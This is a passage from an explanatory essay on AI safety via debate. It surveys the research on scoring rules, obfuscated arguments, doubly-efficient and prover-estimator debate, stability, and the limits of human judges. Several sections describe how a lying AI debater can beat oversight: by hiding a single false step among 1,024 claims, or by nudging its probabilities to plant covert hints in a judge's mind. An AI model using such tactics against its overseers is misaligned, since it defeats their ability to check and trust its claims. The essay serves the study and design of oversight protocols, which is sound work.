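Their remedy is a scoring rule based on the logarithm of the stated probability. The liar then gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09. Debaters do best by stating their real confidence if they train for a high average score instead of the most wins. But the rule can't replace a final check, because somebody still has to find out whether the claim was true.

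Verified quotations come closest to supplying that check, because nobody can fake them. They work only if the source is right and contains the sentence the honest side needs. In one physics debate, the honest debater would probably have lost a branch of the argument for lack of a suitable quotation from Wikipedia.

### A flaw that nobody can find

These rules help an honest debater who knows what is wrong with the lie. Barnes and Christiano found that liars could often get around them with obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither side can find.

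Their simplest example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't find its factors. Alice says it is prime, because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. To say which, he might have to factor the number, and much of modern encryption relies on nobody being able to do that.

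The same trick works for any false claim F if Alice can find a related statement A that neither debater can settle. She makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Alice can then split each claim in the same way, using another statement that neither debater can settle. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. Even if Bob is certain that F is false, his best objection to any claim is that it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false.

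A judge who checks one claim at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong. The judge would also find nothing wrong if the argument were sound and Bob lied that it had a mistake somewhere.

A Go player can also lose without anybody knowing which move was the mistake, but the mistake still affects the final count if the opponent keeps playing well. In a debate, one false claim among 1,024 has no effect on the other 1,023, so a judge who checks only those learns nothing about it. The count only determines who won, though, and it can favor a player whose bad move nobody refuted.

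Barnes and Christiano thought debate could probably cope with the prime number, because a judge can learn that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor therefore proves little. They were more worried about physics, where they could build such arguments for every question they had studied. A reader commenting on their post asked whether other experts could find the flaws, but nobody had tested that systematically. Another suggestion was to debate whether an argument was of this kind. This is difficult because an expert's suspicion may rest on a feeling, built up over many problems, that this approach to the question gets messy.

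They concluded that a judge should trust a long argument only if a random check would probably expose a problem. That requires an argument that is short or that stays correct unless many steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid hidden flaws by making Alice write everything down:

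1. Alice writes out her complete argument, in steps that a person could judge.
2. Bob reads it and either accepts it or names one step that he says is wrong.
3. A person judges that step, and the result decides the debate.

Bob can find the false step because he can check every step. Even against a liar with unlimited computing power, the honest side needs to do little more work than going through the argument once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a formal version of the wish that debates make it "easier to tell the truth than to lie." Within its assumptions, their theorem is the closest thing to a proof of the refutation claim for debaters of limited power.

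The theorem also covers questions people disagree about. In one example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. She leaves out a study she considers clearly flawed, and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree with her. If Bob objects, researchers ask a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction. The honest side wins at least 60% of such debates, so the developer would run several and accept the majority result.

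This version requires that small changes in people's judgments have little effect on the final answer, and a number K measures how sensitive the answer is to them. The number of human judgments needed grows with the square of K but not with the length of the argument, though it can still be enormous. With K equal to 1 and the constants in the published protocol, one disputed step would take about 20 million samples of human judgment. A tighter proof might reduce that number.

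Writing out the argument takes the most work. For a computer program, Alice would have to explain why each piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an AI system's own reasoning may be short while the version a person can judge is too long for the system to produce.

In their 2026 paper on how little a judge needs to read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the same method to every question that debate can decide efficiently. Alice writes out the judge's calculation as well as her argument, and Bob points to a mistake in it. The researchers also prove that a judge who reads at random can't do much better. But Alice can write out the judge's calculation only if everybody knows exactly how the judge works, and nobody can write out a person's judgment like that.

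### Asking the critic for probabilities

Two years after the first theorem, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to do without the full argument. They gave the debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure for it is too high, too low or about right.
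4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice scores points if she correctly says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and more points the further off he is. In the early rounds, his earlier figures are compared with his later ones. At the end, they are compared with a person's judgment instead.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. In the argument with 1,024 claims, he can say that F is false and that each of the first two claims has a 50% chance of being true. His figure for the chosen claim rises to 75% in the next round and continues rising until it reaches 1,023 in 1,024 for the last claim. If a person then finds that claim true, Bob was off by less than a tenth of a percentage point and Alice gains almost nothing.

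A lying Bob can do the same to an honest Alice. If her argument has 1,024 true steps and needs all of them, he can assign each a tiny chance of being false and reject the conclusion. The two cases look the same under the rule, so Bob wins both. An honest Alice needs an argument that doesn't depend so heavily on any one step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition stability. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be no more than

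ρ × ε

where ρ is a fixed number, and lower values mean a more stable argument. In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug say that it works, and Alice claims that most studies support it. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favorable ones. The conclusion can therefore be certain to change only if each favorable study has about a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. For an argument with 1,024 essential steps, ρ is 1,024.

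Mathematical proofs are usually of the second kind. The researchers suggest checking those with software and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. They also need Alice to use only a few subclaims at a time, because their limit on Bob's work grows about eightfold with each one she adds.

The theorem's own history shows that flaws can be hard to find. An earlier version had an error in the definition of stability that broke the main result. Three other researchers found and fixed it, and the corrected paper, dated July 2026, lists them as authors.

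### Making fragile arguments lose

Those three researchers and Brown-Cohen then wrote *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which uses the same condition in a simpler way. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, Bob points this out and wins. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

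In the drug example, if the claim about the majority is false, at least a quarter of the supposedly favorable studies don't support it, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of picking one of them. If the argument has three levels and ρ is 4 at each, he catches a lie at least once in 64 debates on average. An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows she is wrong, and about 190 debates are enough for a 95% chance of catching a lie. By comparison, if each claim rested on 99 others, checking everything would mean judging about 970,000 claims.

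This guarantee holds for every question, while the 2025 theorem guaranteed only that the debaters would be right on most questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Under the 2025 rules, Bob's best strategy depended on Alice's, which would make training harder.

Under this rule, Bob has to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't have to refute anything or know which subclaims are false. The rule makes a lie depend on so many false claims that random checks will find one. This is more like replicating a sample of published studies than playing Go. In the same year, Chen, Kalai and Xi proved a related result without a second debater.

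The paper also proves that no rule can do substantially better if human judgment is a black box that can only be asked questions. Barnes and Christiano were therefore close to right when they concluded in 2020 that an argument has to be robust unless it is short enough to check in full.

Each theorem makes its own demands on the people and systems involved:

| Rule | The debaters must be able to | The judge must |
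|---|---|---|
| Writing everything out (2023) | Write or check the whole argument, and predict human judgments accurately | Be right about one step, or give answers whose average is right |
| Reading very little (2026) | Solve any problem, with unlimited computing power | Follow a procedure that everybody knows exactly |
| Giving probabilities (2025) | Answer every subclaim (Alice), and adapt to the other's strategy with somewhat more computing power (Bob) | Be right about the last subclaim |
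| Penalizing sensitivity (2026) | Answer every subclaim (Alice), and work out how much each one matters (Bob) | Be right about the last subclaim, and accept the rule for combining subclaims |

### What else the judge learns

A judge can reach the correct verdict and still come away with a false impression of something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice can prove that it is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. Nobody asked about maintenance, and Bob has no reason to dispute the hint.

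They analyze the 2023 rules for questions on which people disagree. Those rules have to allow small errors in Alice's probabilities, so she can shift each probability slightly toward her hint. The shifts barely affect her chance of winning, but the judge can learn a lot from them over many rounds. The theorem assumes that Bob is honest and looks for large errors in single rounds, that the steps are uncertain enough to leave Alice some freedom, and that the judge doesn't already know what she is hinting at.

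Holland and colleagues partly remedy this by letting Bob object to a steady drift across many rounds. Looking at 100 rounds together makes it possible to detect shifts about a tenth as large as the smallest detectable in a single round. But the judge then has more to check, and Alice could still hint in other ways, such as by choosing which true facts to mention.

### When human judgment is the standard

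Every rule that leaves the final decision to a person depends on that person being right. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal work on debate treats human judgments as defining what is correct. In their own model, a person who sometimes makes mistakes questions a single AI system.

One of their examples is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. The person checks requirements picked at random and rejects the schedule if any check fails. More checks make a bad schedule less likely to pass, but they also give the person more chances to reject a good one. Someone who wrongly fails 2% of correct items would accept a perfect schedule 82% of the time after ten checks, but only 13% of the time after a hundred. Zhang and colleagues can guarantee a low error rate only if somebody already knows how often the person makes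 mistakes. They also leave out statements that have no definite truth value.

That excludes many questions people would want to ask an advanced AI system. A later replication might show that people misjudged whether a study was flawed, but there may be nothing to check their judgment of a contract's fairness against except more human judgment. The 2023 rules can test whether Alice correctly predicted that three-quarters of people would call the contract fair, but they don't determine which people to ask, how to word the question, or whether those people should hear Bob's objections first, and each of these choices could change the share who agree. None of these rules gives a debate about fairness a final check like the count in Go.
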